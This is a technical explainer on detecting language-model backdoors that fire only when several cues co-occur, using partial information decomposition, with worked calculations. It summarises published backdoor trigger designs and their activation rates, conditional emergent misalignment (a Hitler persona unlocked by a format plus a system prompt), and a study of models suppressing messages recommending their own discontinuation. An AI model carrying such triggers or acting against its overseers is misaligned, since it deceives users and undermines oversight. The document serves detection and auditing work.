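# Detecting behaviour triggered only by combinations of cues using information decomposition

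## Behaviour that needs several cues, and how information is split into parts

Some machine-learning models behave normally on nearly every input and change their behaviour only when particular features appear together. Partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that dates from 2010, measures how much an outcome depends on several features jointly and how much on each separately, so it is a natural candidate for finding such behaviour.

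In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a language model that labels the emotion in short messages. It labels them sensibly when only the instruction contains the word "instantly" or only the message contains the word "frankly". When both words are in place, the model answers "joy", however sad or angry the message is. In tests, it answered "joy" on every message with both words in place, and on under 2.06% of those where the trigger was incomplete.

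A tester who does not know the two words might add each word from a list of suspects to a batch of clean prompts and count how many answers change. "Instantly" and "frankly" each change almost nothing on their own, so a tester who makes no mistakes still removes both from the list. Two possible cues give four kinds of prompt (neither cue, only the first, only the second, both), and testing one word at a time covers all of them except the last, where the behaviour occurs. Testing pairs would close the gap, but 1,000 candidate words require 499,500 pair tests, compared with 1,000 single tests. Waiting for the pair to turn up in ordinary use is also slow. If each word occurs in one prompt in a hundred, independently of the other, both occur in one prompt in ten thousand.

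### Backdoors, cues and combined triggers

Security researchers call such planted behaviour a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a backdoor pattern as a change or insertion in the input that triggers behaviour chosen by an adversary who has poisoned the model's training. Its glossary adds, under the related term "trojan", that the trigger must be rare in normal operation so that users don't grow suspicious. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on finding backdoors in small add-on modules for language models, stresses that the behaviour is conditional and stays dormant on harmless inputs.

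A cue is any feature of the input, such as a word, a format, a topic or an image patch, that may affect what a model does. A combined trigger is a set of cues that sets off a behaviour only when all of them are present (a logical AND). The activation rate is the share of test inputs of a given kind on which the behaviour occurs, and the false-trigger rate is the activation rate when only some of the required cues are present. An attacker wants an activation rate near 100% with the full set and a false-trigger rate near zero. The same definitions would apply if a model learned to depend on two cues from ordinary training data, without an attacker.

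Terminology varies between papers. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, uses "multi-trigger" for attacks in which all the triggers must appear together. *LoRAScan* uses the same word for models with several triggers that each work alone, and "composite" for models that need every trigger. The difference between needing all the triggers (AND) and needing any one of them (OR) matters to a tester, because testing triggers one at a time finds an OR immediately.

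### Information in bits

Information theory puts a number on how much a cue matters by starting from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over the possible values of Y and p(y) is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A behaviour that occurs on half of all inputs has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. One that occurs on a quarter of inputs has ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 = 0.811 bits, and one that never occurs has none.

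Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty on learning the value of another variable:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a behaviour occurs on half of all inputs, on 90% of those with a certain cue and 10% of those without it. Without knowing whether the cue is present, the uncertainty about the behaviour is 1 bit. Knowing this reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 split, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains that mutual information works well across fields because it is zero only when two variables are independent. It therefore detects any form of dependence, whereas correlation mainly detects relationships that run steadily in one direction.

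Conditional mutual information, I(X₁; Y | X₂), is the mutual information between X₁ and Y, calculated separately for each value of X₂ and then averaged. Suppose each cue is present half the time, and a behaviour copies cue 1 when cue 2 is present and is a coin toss when cue 2 is absent. Cue 1 provides 1 bit of information about the behaviour when cue 2 is present and none when it is absent, so the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits.

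Conditioning on a second cue can raise or lower the mutual information between a cue and the behaviour. *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering* (Banerjee, 2025) illustrates this with two small cases. If two cues are always identical and the behaviour copies them, each cue alone provides 1 bit of information about the behaviour, but none once the other is known. If the behaviour depends on whether the cues differ, each cue alone provides no information, but 1 bit once the other is known. Mutual information therefore mixes contributions that disappear when a second cue is known with others that appear only then.

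The two quantities fit together in the chain rule, which gives the information that both cues carry as a pair:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = I(X₂; Y) + I(X₁; Y | X₂)

### Four parts and three equations

Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012) note in *Multivariate information measures* that the joint figure on the left of the chain rule does not separate the contributions of the individual variables. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed a framework called partial information decomposition (PID) to split this figure into parts, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. The sources are the variables that carry information, and the target is the variable they carry information about. In a backdoor test, the sources are the cues and the target is the behaviour, scored 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not.

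Liardi and colleagues explain the idea with a pair of letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other the instructions for decrypting it, neither is any use without its partner. If both letters hold the same plain message, either will do. A decomposition with two sources has a part for each of these cases, and two more for what lies between:

- Synergy is information about the target available only from the sources taken together (the encrypted letter and its key).
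- Redundancy is information about the target that each source carries on its own (the two copies).
- Unique information is information about the target that one source carries and the other does not. There are two such parts, one for each source.

Three equations tie the parts to quantities that anyone can calculate from the probabilities:

I(X₁; Y) = Redundancy + Unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = Redundancy + Unique₂

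I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Redundancy + Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Synergy

The three equations have four unknowns on the right, so they leave one free. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) describes this freedom exactly. From any solution, we can move some number of bits, δ, out of each unique part and add δ to both redundancy and synergy, and all three equations still hold. Collecting more data does not help, since even perfect knowledge of every probability fixes only the left-hand sides. Choosing a single solution requires one more definition, usually a redundancy measure, which is a rule for how much of what the two sources carry counts as the same information. Researchers have proposed many such rules and disagree about which is right.

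Part of the answer needs no such rule. Add the first two equations, subtract the third, and the unique parts cancel:

I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Redundancy − Synergy

This difference is the co-information. It is positive when redundancy exceeds synergy and negative when synergy is larger. Older papers often report the interaction information, which for three variables is the same number with the opposite sign, so comparing results requires knowing which one each paper uses. Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, notes that if none of the parts can be negative, a co-information of −0.2 bits guarantees at least 0.2 bits of synergy, whichever redundancy measure is used.

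Co-information can be zero even when the sources interact, because redundancy and synergy can cancel out. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example in which the target consists of a letter and a digit. Either source alone determines the letter, which is 1 bit of redundancy, but it takes both to determine the digit, which is 1 bit of synergy. The co-information is 0, the same as if the sources didn't interact, so a detector that relied on co-information alone would miss this case.

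The simplest rule for closing the system is the minimum mutual information rule, or MMI. It sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source informations:

Redundancy = min[ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) ]

The weaker source then has no unique information, because the rule treats all of its information as already present in the stronger source. Synergy becomes the joint information minus the stronger source's information, which is what the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known.

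Barrett had good reason to adopt MMI, because he proved that several quite different earlier definitions all reduce to it when a single target variable is jointly Gaussian with its sources. Cues that are either present or absent are not Gaussian, so for them MMI is a convention. Van Santen and colleagues show that MMI gives the largest redundancy, and therefore the largest synergy, of any split without negative parts. For such splits, synergy therefore lies between the negative part of the co-information and its value under MMI.

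### Three truth tables

Suppose a tester builds prompts and tosses a fair coin for each cue to decide whether to include it. These designed inputs differ from inputs observed in ordinary use, where the tester doesn't control how often cues appear or which ones appear together. With two independent fair coins, all four combinations of two cues are equally common. The XOR and AND columns below use this setting. In the last column, a single coin decides both cues, so they are either both present or both absent, and the other two combinations never occur.

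| Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Behaviour under XOR | Behaviour under AND | Behaviour with identical cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | never arises |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | never arises |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a behaviour that occurs when exactly one of the two cues is present. Half of all prompts show it, so its entropy is 1 bit. It is equally common among prompts with and without cue 1, which means that knowing cue 1 removes no uncertainty. By symmetry, neither does knowing cue 2. The two cues together determine the behaviour, so the joint information is 1 bit. Since each cue alone carries 0 bits, the redundant and unique parts are zero and the whole bit is synergy. This holds for any redundancy measure, provided again that no part is negative.

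Identical cues are the opposite extreme. Either cue alone determines the behaviour, so each carries 1 bit, and the pair also carries 1 bit because the second cue adds nothing to the first. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Redundancy cannot exceed the 1 bit that each cue carries, so it must be exactly 1 bit, and synergy must be zero.

AND is the combined trigger, and it takes slightly more work. The behaviour occurs on one prompt in four, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. When cue 1 is absent the behaviour never occurs and no uncertainty remains. When cue 1 is present, the outcome hangs on the coin toss for cue 2, which leaves 1 bit. Averaged over the two cases the remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and so

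I(X₁; Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits

Cue 2 also provides 0.311 bits of information about the behaviour. The two cues together determine the behaviour, so their joint information equals its full entropy of 0.811 bits, and the co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits. Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.311 bits, neither cue has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

| Quantity, in bits | XOR | AND | Identical cues |
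|---|---|---|---|
| Information from cue 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Information from cue 2 | 0 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Information from both together | 1 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Co-information | −1 | −0.189 | 1 |
| Redundancy under MMI | 0 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Unique information under MMI (each cue) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy under MMI | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the AND column depends on the choice of MMI. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that the AND gate should be split differently, with no redundancy, because its two inputs are independent and so have no information about each other. Each input then has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.189 bits. Both splits satisfy all three equations. Van Santen and colleagues regard both as defensible, because the three mutual informations don't show whether the 0.311 bits from one input have the same content as the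 0.311 bits from the other.

On either reading, a combined trigger is only partly synergistic. Synergy makes up about 62% of the joint information under MMI and about 23% at the other end of the range. The rest is there because each cue, considered on its own, raises the chance of the behaviour. The activation rate is 25% over all the designed prompts, 50% among those with cue 1, and zero among those without it. In a test of 1,000 such prompts, the tester would see roughly 250 activations among the 500 or so with cue 1 and none among the others, and could identify cue 1 as suspicious without any decomposition.

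Cue 1 provides 0.311 bits in the designed test, even though the tester who tried "instantly" by itself found nothing, because the two tests use cue 2 differently. One-at-a-time testing leaves cue 2 out of every prompt, while the designed test includes it in half of them, so a prompt with cue 1 has an even chance of completing the trigger. If cue 2 appeared in only one prompt in a hundred, and cue 1 still in half, the information from cue 1 would fall to about 0.005 bits, and if cue 2 never appeared, it would fall to zero.

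High synergy also doesn't make a behaviour hard to find. XOR is pure synergy, but testing one cue at a time detects it, because adding either cue to a clean prompt triggers the behaviour. AND has less synergy, but this test misses it because the behaviour needs both cues.

If either cue is enough to trigger the behaviour (the OR case), it occurs on three prompts in four, and every figure is the same as in the AND column: 0.311 bits from each cue, 0.811 bits jointly, and 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI. The figures match because OR turns into AND when one swaps the labels "present" and "absent" for both cues and "occurs" and "does not occur" for the behaviour. Information measures do not depend on labels, an invariance that Liardi and colleagues count as a basic principle of the field. With fair cues, a synergy of 0.5 bits therefore fits a model with two separate one-word backdoors as well as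 it fits a model with one backdoor that needs both words.

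## Models shown to act only when cues are combined

Researchers have measured how often backdoors planted in several models activate when the prompt contains neither cue, either cue alone, or both, though they have not always tested all four kinds of prompt. Similar measurements have since revealed context-dependent behaviour in models that nobody set out to attack.

### From pictures and questions to pairs of words

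An early experiment used models that answer questions about pictures. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) put a small patch in the centre of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question. With both in place, the model answered "wallet", whatever the question was. For their best patch, the average activation rate over eight models was 98.3% with both cues, 1.1% with the word alone and under 0.3% with the patch alone. On untouched inputs, the models were about as accurate as models without a backdoor.

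Squares of a single colour worked much less well. The activation rate with both cues reached 80.1% at best, and the word alone set off the behaviour on almost 30% of questions. Walmer and colleagues attribute this to the object detector that processes each picture before the rest of the model receives it. The detector can distort or miss a plain square, and the model then learns to rely on the word.

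In 2023, Huang and colleagues put both cues in text, using the words "instantly" and "frankly" together to trigger the answer "joy". They tested seven incorrect versions of this trigger on a backdoored model built on LLaMA-7B and on a clean model trained the same way but without the backdoor.

| Position of the words | "Joy" from the backdoored model | "Joy" from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| "Instantly" in the instruction, "frankly" in the message | 100% | 16.50% |
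| Only "instantly", in the instruction | 1.30% | 2.29% |
| Only "frankly", in the message | 1.70% | 2.41% |
| Both in the instruction | 2.06% | 2.97% |
| Both in the message | 1.62% | 2.81% |
| Both, but swapped | 1.07% | 2.49% |
| Only "frankly", in the instruction | 0.87% | 2.33% |
| Only "instantly", in the message | 0.91% | 2.17% |

The first row counts all messages, including joyful ones. The other rows leave out messages for which "joy" is the right answer, so they count only mistakes. The rates of 1% to 2% are slightly lower than the clean model's rate for the same mistake, so an incomplete trigger has no visible effect on this model.

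In three of the rows, both words are in the prompt but in the wrong places, and the model still behaves normally. The first cue is therefore "instantly" in the instruction, not in the message. A tester who recorded only whether each word occurs would group the 100% row with rows near 1% or 2%, and the behaviour would look far less regular than it is.

Backdoors leak when the attacker plants too few examples. With the full trigger in 1% of the training data, a model called GPT-J-6B answered "joy" on 81.50% of messages with both words, but also on 32.94% of those with only "instantly" in the instruction. At 3%, the rates were 96.17% and 3.44%. LLaMA-30B, a larger model, gave a more erratic series:

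| Training data with the full trigger | "Instantly" alone | "Frankly" alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | 39.38% | 50.77% |
| 5% | 0.87% | 0.24% | 50.27% |
| 10% | 1.19% | 0.36% | 100% |

The first two rows show almost the same activation rate with both words but different behaviour. In the first, "frankly" accounts for most of the activation, so a tester who tries one word at a time will find the behaviour. In the second, the model activates only when both words are present, and then only half the time, so single-word tests find nothing and a few tests of the pair could miss it too.

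One cue tends to activate the backdoor on its own much more often than the other. When Huang and colleagues combined a red patch on a picture with the word "perhaps" in the question, the word alone sometimes activated the backdoor on more than 60% of inputs, while the patch alone almost never did. Walmer and colleagues saw the same imbalance two years earlier.

### Cues that are not words

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) combined the token "cf" at the start of a prompt with a minimum prompt length, counted in tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads). In the first version, "cf" dominated, and the model began to misbehave on prompts that were still too short. In the final version, the activation rate on short prompts stayed close to a clean model's rate, even when the prompts began with "cf", and the backdoor worked reliably once the prompt was long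 enough.

Testers could easily miss this. A list of suspicious words doesn't include length, and "cf" looks harmless in short prompts no matter how often testers try it. But real conversations naturally get longer. In a related experiment, Wen and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by length alone. The model produced a planted email command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and in 78.1% of those with 700 or more.

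Length also has no natural cut-off, so anyone who treats it as a yes-or-no cue has to choose one, and a bad choice will reduce the measured difference between the cells. Another of their models, with a threshold of 64 tokens, revealed its hidden instructions on 15% of 60-token prompts and reached 100% only at 67 tokens.

Cues can also be defined by meaning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to favour wealth redistribution when a user both claims a federal job, for example at the Department of Justice, and asks for a position on policy. They describe the model's views as unremarkable when only one condition is met. Their description is weaker evidence than a set of activation rates, but the case is closer to what an auditor might worry about, because there are too many ways to mention a government job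 for a list of words to cover.

A low activation rate on ordinary prompts doesn't show that a trigger needs all its parts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports backdoors with two- or three-word triggers that activate on over 96% of triggered queries and at most 0.3% of general ones. But general queries seldom contain any of the trigger words, and even single-word triggers activated on only 0.8% to 1.2% of these queries. A model that needed just one of its three trigger words could therefore pass this test too, and only prompts containing part of the trigger would expose it.

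### Triggers that work alone, and one that half works

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three separate triggers in one model that classifies text, for example as positive or toxic. The triggers form an OR, meaning that any one of them can produce the attacker's wrong label. On LLaMA 3.2-3B, "James Bond" produced that label 88.21% of the time, "Martin King" 90.23% and "Paris France" 91.47%. An unrelated phrase, "Tom Jerry", produced it 20.98% of the time, which is roughly the model's ordinary error rate.

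The two words within a single phrase behave differently, though. In a model with only the "James Bond" trigger, Sivapiromrat and colleagues measured error rates of 42.73% for "James", 40.76% for "Bond" and 86.76% for the full name. Each word alone adds a little over 20 percentage points to a baseline of about 20%. If the two effects simply added up, the full name would reach about 63%, so the remaining 23 points or so come from the combination.

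The rate also depends on how close together the words are. One extra word between them reduced it to 74.28%, and 20 extra words reduced it to 43.72%, about the same as for "James" alone. The model responds to each word alone and more strongly to the pair, so neither AND nor OR describes it well.

### Conditional misalignment

Models can also learn context-dependent behaviour without an attacker. Training a model on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this behaviour often survives in contexts that resemble the bad examples, even when mixing in harmless training data seems to have removed it.

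After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, under 0.4% of its answers to eight open questions, including how to make a quick buck, were misaligned. When the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) required each answer to be written as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were under 2.1% and 31.2%.

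A second experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when a user who wanted to make a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 1.4% when a user was choosing historical guests for a dinner party that served seafood. It gave none to versions of these questions without fish or the sea, such as one where the user was bored on a road trip.

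These patterns mostly need only one cue added to the prompt, so testing cues one at a time would catch them if the tester thinks to try Python strings or fishing trips. However, the topic of the question may act as a second cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained another GPT-4o model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. Under the coding prompt, its remaining misaligned answers were mostly on two of the eight questions.

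One of their experiments accidentally produced a real AND. The training data for GPT-4.1 included 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, each with an instruction to put the answer between two fixed markers. Models trained on this data link the format to the persona, and when asked their name in that format, they claim to be Hitler 31% of the time. As a safeguard, Dubiński and colleagues added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, so that the model would link the odd answers to the instruction and behave normally without it.

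With the format alone, seven of the ten models trained this way claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With both the format and the system prompt, the rate was nearly 100%. The researchers found nothing unusual without the format. The safeguard turned a backdoor with one cue into a more reliable one that needs two.

The second cue also needed less exact wording than a planted password. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some models, but in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it.

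### Experiments that vary many circumstances at once

Most of these tests compare two or four kinds of prompt. A factorial experiment varies several factors independently, which makes it the natural way to look for combinations of cues that nobody planted.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models in 11 settings where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message recommending that the model be discontinued. The experiments varied 12 factors, including whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want and whether someone will review its actions. Across 628,653 samples, the largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, and instructions about acting independently or avoiding misaligned behaviour.

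Their analysis gives each factor its own effect on the odds of misbehaviour, so a factor that doubles the odds does so whatever the other factors are. These effects alone don't distinguish an AND from an OR. Suppose each of two factors adds 10 to a score, and a model almost always misbehaves when the score reaches 5 and almost never when it is −5 or lower. If the score starts at −15, the behaviour needs both factors. If it starts at −5, either one is enough. Each factor's effect is 10 in both cases, and only the starting score differs.

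The method doesn't fit behaviour in which cues have a stronger effect together than their separate effects would produce. For example, "James" and "Bond" each roughly triple the odds of the wrong label when they appear alone. If both effects applied in full, the pair would produce that label about 67% of the time, but the measured rate is 87%.

A more direct approach is to calculate the activation rate in every cell. Järviniemi and colleagues sampled the factors independently and released their transcripts, so others can do this for any two factors. It isn't feasible for all 12 together, because some have as many as eight values and there are about 7.4 million possible combinations, more than ten times the number of samples. The behaviour is also rare. The researchers typically saw no cases in their first versions and had to adjust the settings to produce some.

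In a setting where the assistant has to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, three Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless there was a goal conflict. The conflict is therefore close to necessary for failure in those models. We would need the rates for each pair of factors to tell whether it is enough by itself or needs a second factor, such as a stated goal.

Changing one factor at a time takes fewer tests but leaves most combinations untested. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) reports this kind of test on an agent based on Qwen3-235B. The agent misbehaved in 79.7% of cases at baseline, where the stakes were high, the goal was explicit and the environment immediately blocked misaligned actions. Lowering the stakes reduced this to 68.4%, leaving the goal implicit reduced it to 61.7%, and giving the least feedback raised it to 93.5%. None of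 these tests combined low stakes with an implicit goal, so they can't show whether the two interact. The paper also compares results from two different baselines and concludes that a factor's effect depends on the baseline.

### Which of these a synergy score should catch

The table sorts the main cases by activation rate. The "clean rate" is how often a model without the backdoor happens to give the same answer.

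| Cues | Neither cue | One cue | Both cues | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best patch and "consider" | Normal accuracy | Under 0.3% (patch), 1.1% (word) | 98.3% | AND |
| "Instantly" and "frankly", LLaMA-7B | Normal accuracy | 1.3%, 1.7% | 100% | AND |
| "cf" and a long prompt | Near clean rate | Near clean rate with "cf" | Reliable | AND |
| Answer format and system prompt | Nothing unusual | At most 1% with the format, in most models | Nearly 100% | AND, by accident |
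| "James" and "Bond" | About 20% | 43%, 41% | 87% | Between AND and OR |
| "James Bond", "Martin King", "Paris France" | 21% | 88% to 91% | One is enough | OR |
| Request for a Python string, GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | No second cue | Single cue |
| Fishing or the sea, GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% | No second cue | Single cue |

A synergy score should detect the four AND cases if the tester includes both cues and each appears in about half of the prompts. The rates in these cases are close to those in the ideal truth table, so their synergy should be close to the ideal value. "James" and "Bond" should score lower because each word has a clear effect by itself.

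Single-cue patterns should have synergy close to zero. If a tester pairs the request for a Python string with an irrelevant word, the word adds no information, and the tester can detect the problem from the mutual information between the request and the behaviour. The leaky LLaMA-30B backdoor, with 39% for "frankly" alone and 51% for both words, would also show very little synergy.

An OR can score as high as an AND, so after a high score the tester should recheck the prompts with a single cue. On these prompts, the activation rate is close to the clean rate for an AND and close to its maximum for an OR.

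## From a behavioural test to a synergy score

A tester can calculate a synergy score for any pair of cues in eight steps. Several of these steps involve choices that change the score even though the model stays the same.

### The eight steps

1. Name the candidate cues. The score covers only the cues on the tester's list, and each needs a definition precise enough to decide whether a prompt contains it. The right definition can depend on how the model was trained. Huang and colleagues first trained their models to ignore either word on its own, and these models still activated when both words were in the same part of the prompt. Position began to matter only after they added training examples with misplaced words.

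2. Decide how often each cue appears. The simplest design gives each of the four combinations the same number of prompts (equal cells). This assumes that every combination can exist. Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Information Decomposition*, describe an animal shelter that records "dog", "cat" and "other" as separate yes-or-no fields, along with the animal's sex. The four fields have 16 combinations, but only six are possible, because no animal is both a dog and a cat. The remedy is to merge the three animal fields into one with three values. A tester should do the same with cues such as "under 100 tokens" and "over 500 tokens".

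3. Run the model. The cells should differ only in their cues, so the tester adds the cues to the same set of base prompts. Huang and colleagues did this with 1,000 test messages and averaged three runs. The step assumes that adding a cue changes nothing else that matters. Even one extra word makes a prompt longer, and length can itself be a trigger.

4. Score each answer 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A badly chosen behaviour can create synergy. In another example from Bohm and colleagues, one switch selects the row and another the column in a square of four lights. Each switch provides 1 bit about which light is on, the pair provides 2 bits, and by their definition there is no synergy. But a tester who recorded only whether the bottom-right light was on would see an AND. Similarly, if one cue makes a model's answers rude and another makes them wrong, scoring answers as "rude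 and wrong" turns two separate effects into an apparent combined trigger.

5. Tabulate the activation rate in each cell. Each rate is an average over everything the table leaves out. A rate of 50% could mean that the model misbehaves at random, or that it always misbehaves on half of the topics, in which case the topic is a further cue.

6. Calculate three mutual informations, one for each cue and one for the pair. This requires only the activation rates and the share of prompts in each cell, although rates from small samples tend to inflate the synergy.

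7. Split the information into parts. This requires a redundancy measure, and other measures would divide the same bits differently. A tester who doesn't want to choose can report a range, from the negative part of the co-information up to the synergy under MMI.

8. Compare the score with a null, meaning the scores to expect if the effect in question did not exist. The simplest method is to shuffle the recorded outcomes among the prompts many times and recalculate the synergy each time. A real score far above the shuffled ones rules out chance. It doesn't show that the behaviour needs both cues, because two cues with separate effects can pass this test too.

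The arithmetic in step 6 is short. For a yes-or-no behaviour, entropy depends only on the activation rate r:

h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

The joint information is the entropy at the overall activation rate, minus the average entropy within the four cells:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = h(r̄) − Σ w h(r)

Here w is a cell's share of the prompts, r is its activation rate and r̄ is the overall rate. The same formula gives the information from a single cue when applied to two larger cells, one for prompts with the cue and one for prompts without it.

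### A worked example

The words "instantly" and "frankly" form a nearly perfect combined trigger in the LLaMA-7B model. The table uses the activation rates that Huang and colleagues measured. They reported no rate for this model on prompts with neither word, so the calculation assumes 1%.

| "Instantly" | "Frankly" | Share of prompts | Activation rate | Entropy within the cell, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
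| No | No | 25% | 0.010 | 0.081 |
| Yes | No | 25% | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| No | Yes | 25% | 0.017 | 0.124 |
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 1.000 | 0 |

The overall activation rate is the average of the four, 0.26, and the entropy at that rate is 0.8267 bits. The average entropy within the cells is 0.0763 bits. The two words together therefore provide 0.8267 − 0.0763 = 0.750 bits of information about the behaviour.

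To measure "instantly" alone, the tester merges the rows in pairs. The activation rate is 0.5065 among prompts with the word and 0.0135 among those without it. The entropies at these rates are 0.9999 and 0.1032 bits. Their average is 0.5515, so "instantly" provides 0.8267 − 0.5515 = 0.275 bits. For "frankly" the rates are 0.5085 and 0.0115, and the same calculation gives 0.282 bits.

The co-information is 0.275 + 0.282 − 0.750, or about −0.194 bits, which guarantees at least 0.194 bits of synergy. MMI splits the total as follows:

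| Part under MMI | Bits |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.275 |
| Unique to "instantly" | 0 |
| Unique to "frankly" | 0.006 |
| Synergy | 0.469 |

A perfect AND has 0.5 bits of synergy under MMI, so the small leaks in this model make little difference. The rate assumed for prompts with neither word matters even less. If the model answered "joy" on 3% of those prompts, the joint information would fall to 0.730 bits and the synergy would be 0.470 bits.

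How the behaviour is defined matters more. The measured rates for incomplete triggers leave out messages for which "joy" is correct. Judging by the clean model, if a tester counted every "joy", the rate would be about 16% in each of the three cells without the full trigger. The synergy under MMI would then fall from 0.47 to about 0.33 bits, even though the model had not changed.

### The same trigger with rare cues

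Suppose a behaviour is a perfect AND of two cues, each appearing independently in 1% of prompts. Both cues appear in one prompt in 10,000, so the behaviour has an entropy of only 0.00147 bits. The cues determine the behaviour completely, so their joint information about it is also 0.00147 bits.

If cue 1 is absent, the behaviour never occurs. If cue 1 is present, the behaviour occurs 1% of the time, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty. Since only 1% of prompts contain cue 1, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.00081 bits, and cue 1 provides 0.00147 − 0.00081, or about 0.00067 bits. The table compares three frequencies, and its last column gives the guaranteed synergy followed by the synergy under MMI.

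| Share of prompts with each cue | Expected activations per 10,000 prompts | Joint information | Each cue alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.013 to 0.047 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.00147 | 0.00067 | 0.00014 to 0.00081 |

The model is the same in all three rows, but the synergy under MMI is about 600 times smaller in the last row than in the first. A synergy score therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as the model. An alarm with a threshold of 0.1 bits would detect this trigger in the first row and miss it in the other two.

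Dividing synergy by the joint information makes the rows easier to compare. Under MMI, synergy makes up 62% of the joint information in the first row and 55% in the last. But this division doesn't make up for having too few observations. If each cue appears independently in 1% of prompts, a sample of 10,000 will have about 9,801 prompts with neither cue, 99 with only the first, 99 with only the second and one with both. There is a 37% chance that no prompt contains both, in which case the tester sees no activations.

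Equal cells don't give an AND its highest possible score. If each cue appeared in 70% of prompts, the synergy under MMI would be 0.617 bits, because the behaviour would occur in about half of prompts. Equal cells are useful because they measure all four rates equally well. With those rates, a tester can calculate the score for any other cell shares, such as those for cues that each appear in 1% of prompts, without waiting for rare prompts.

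### Why set the cues instead of observing them

A company that runs a model already has records of ordinary use, but these may not be enough to calculate synergy without a designed test. One problem is that a rare combination of cues may never occur in the records, in which case no calculation can recover its activation rate from them.

Bohm and colleagues consider a case in which the behaviour occurs with either cue alone and doesn't occur when both are absent, but nobody has observed the two cues together. The complete rule could be OR or XOR, or anything in between if the model behaves randomly. By their definition, the synergy could be anywhere from 0.189 bits to 1 bit. They recommend calculating the score for every way of filling in the missing data, or for a large sample of them, and reporting the whole range.

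The same reasoning applies to a combined trigger. Suppose the records contain no activations in the three cells with at most one cue, and no prompts with both cues. A harmless model and a model with a perfect combined trigger would produce identical records, so the synergy, as Bohm and colleagues define it, could be anything from 0 to 0.189 bits.

Even fairly rich data can have gaps. Bohm and colleagues studied how seven genes, each recorded as on or off, relate to resistance to a cancer drug. Their 536 cell lines covered all but four of the 128 possible combinations, leaving 16 ways to fill the gaps by marking each missing combination yes or no.

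Correlated cues distort the score even when every cell has plenty of data. For example, the behaviour might be a perfect AND of two cues, where 40% of prompts contain both cues, 40% contain neither, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second. Each cue still appears in half the prompts, but the two usually appear together.

| Perfect AND | Independent cues | Correlated cues |
|---|---|---|
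| Joint information | 0.811 | 0.971 |
| Each cue alone | 0.311 | 0.610 |
| Co-information | −0.189 | +0.249 |
| Synergy under MMI | 0.5 | 0.361 |

The co-information has changed sign, so a tester who relied on it would report that redundancy exceeds synergy and that synergy is not guaranteed. In the extreme case, where the cues always occur together, synergy falls to zero, as in the earlier truth table for identical cues.

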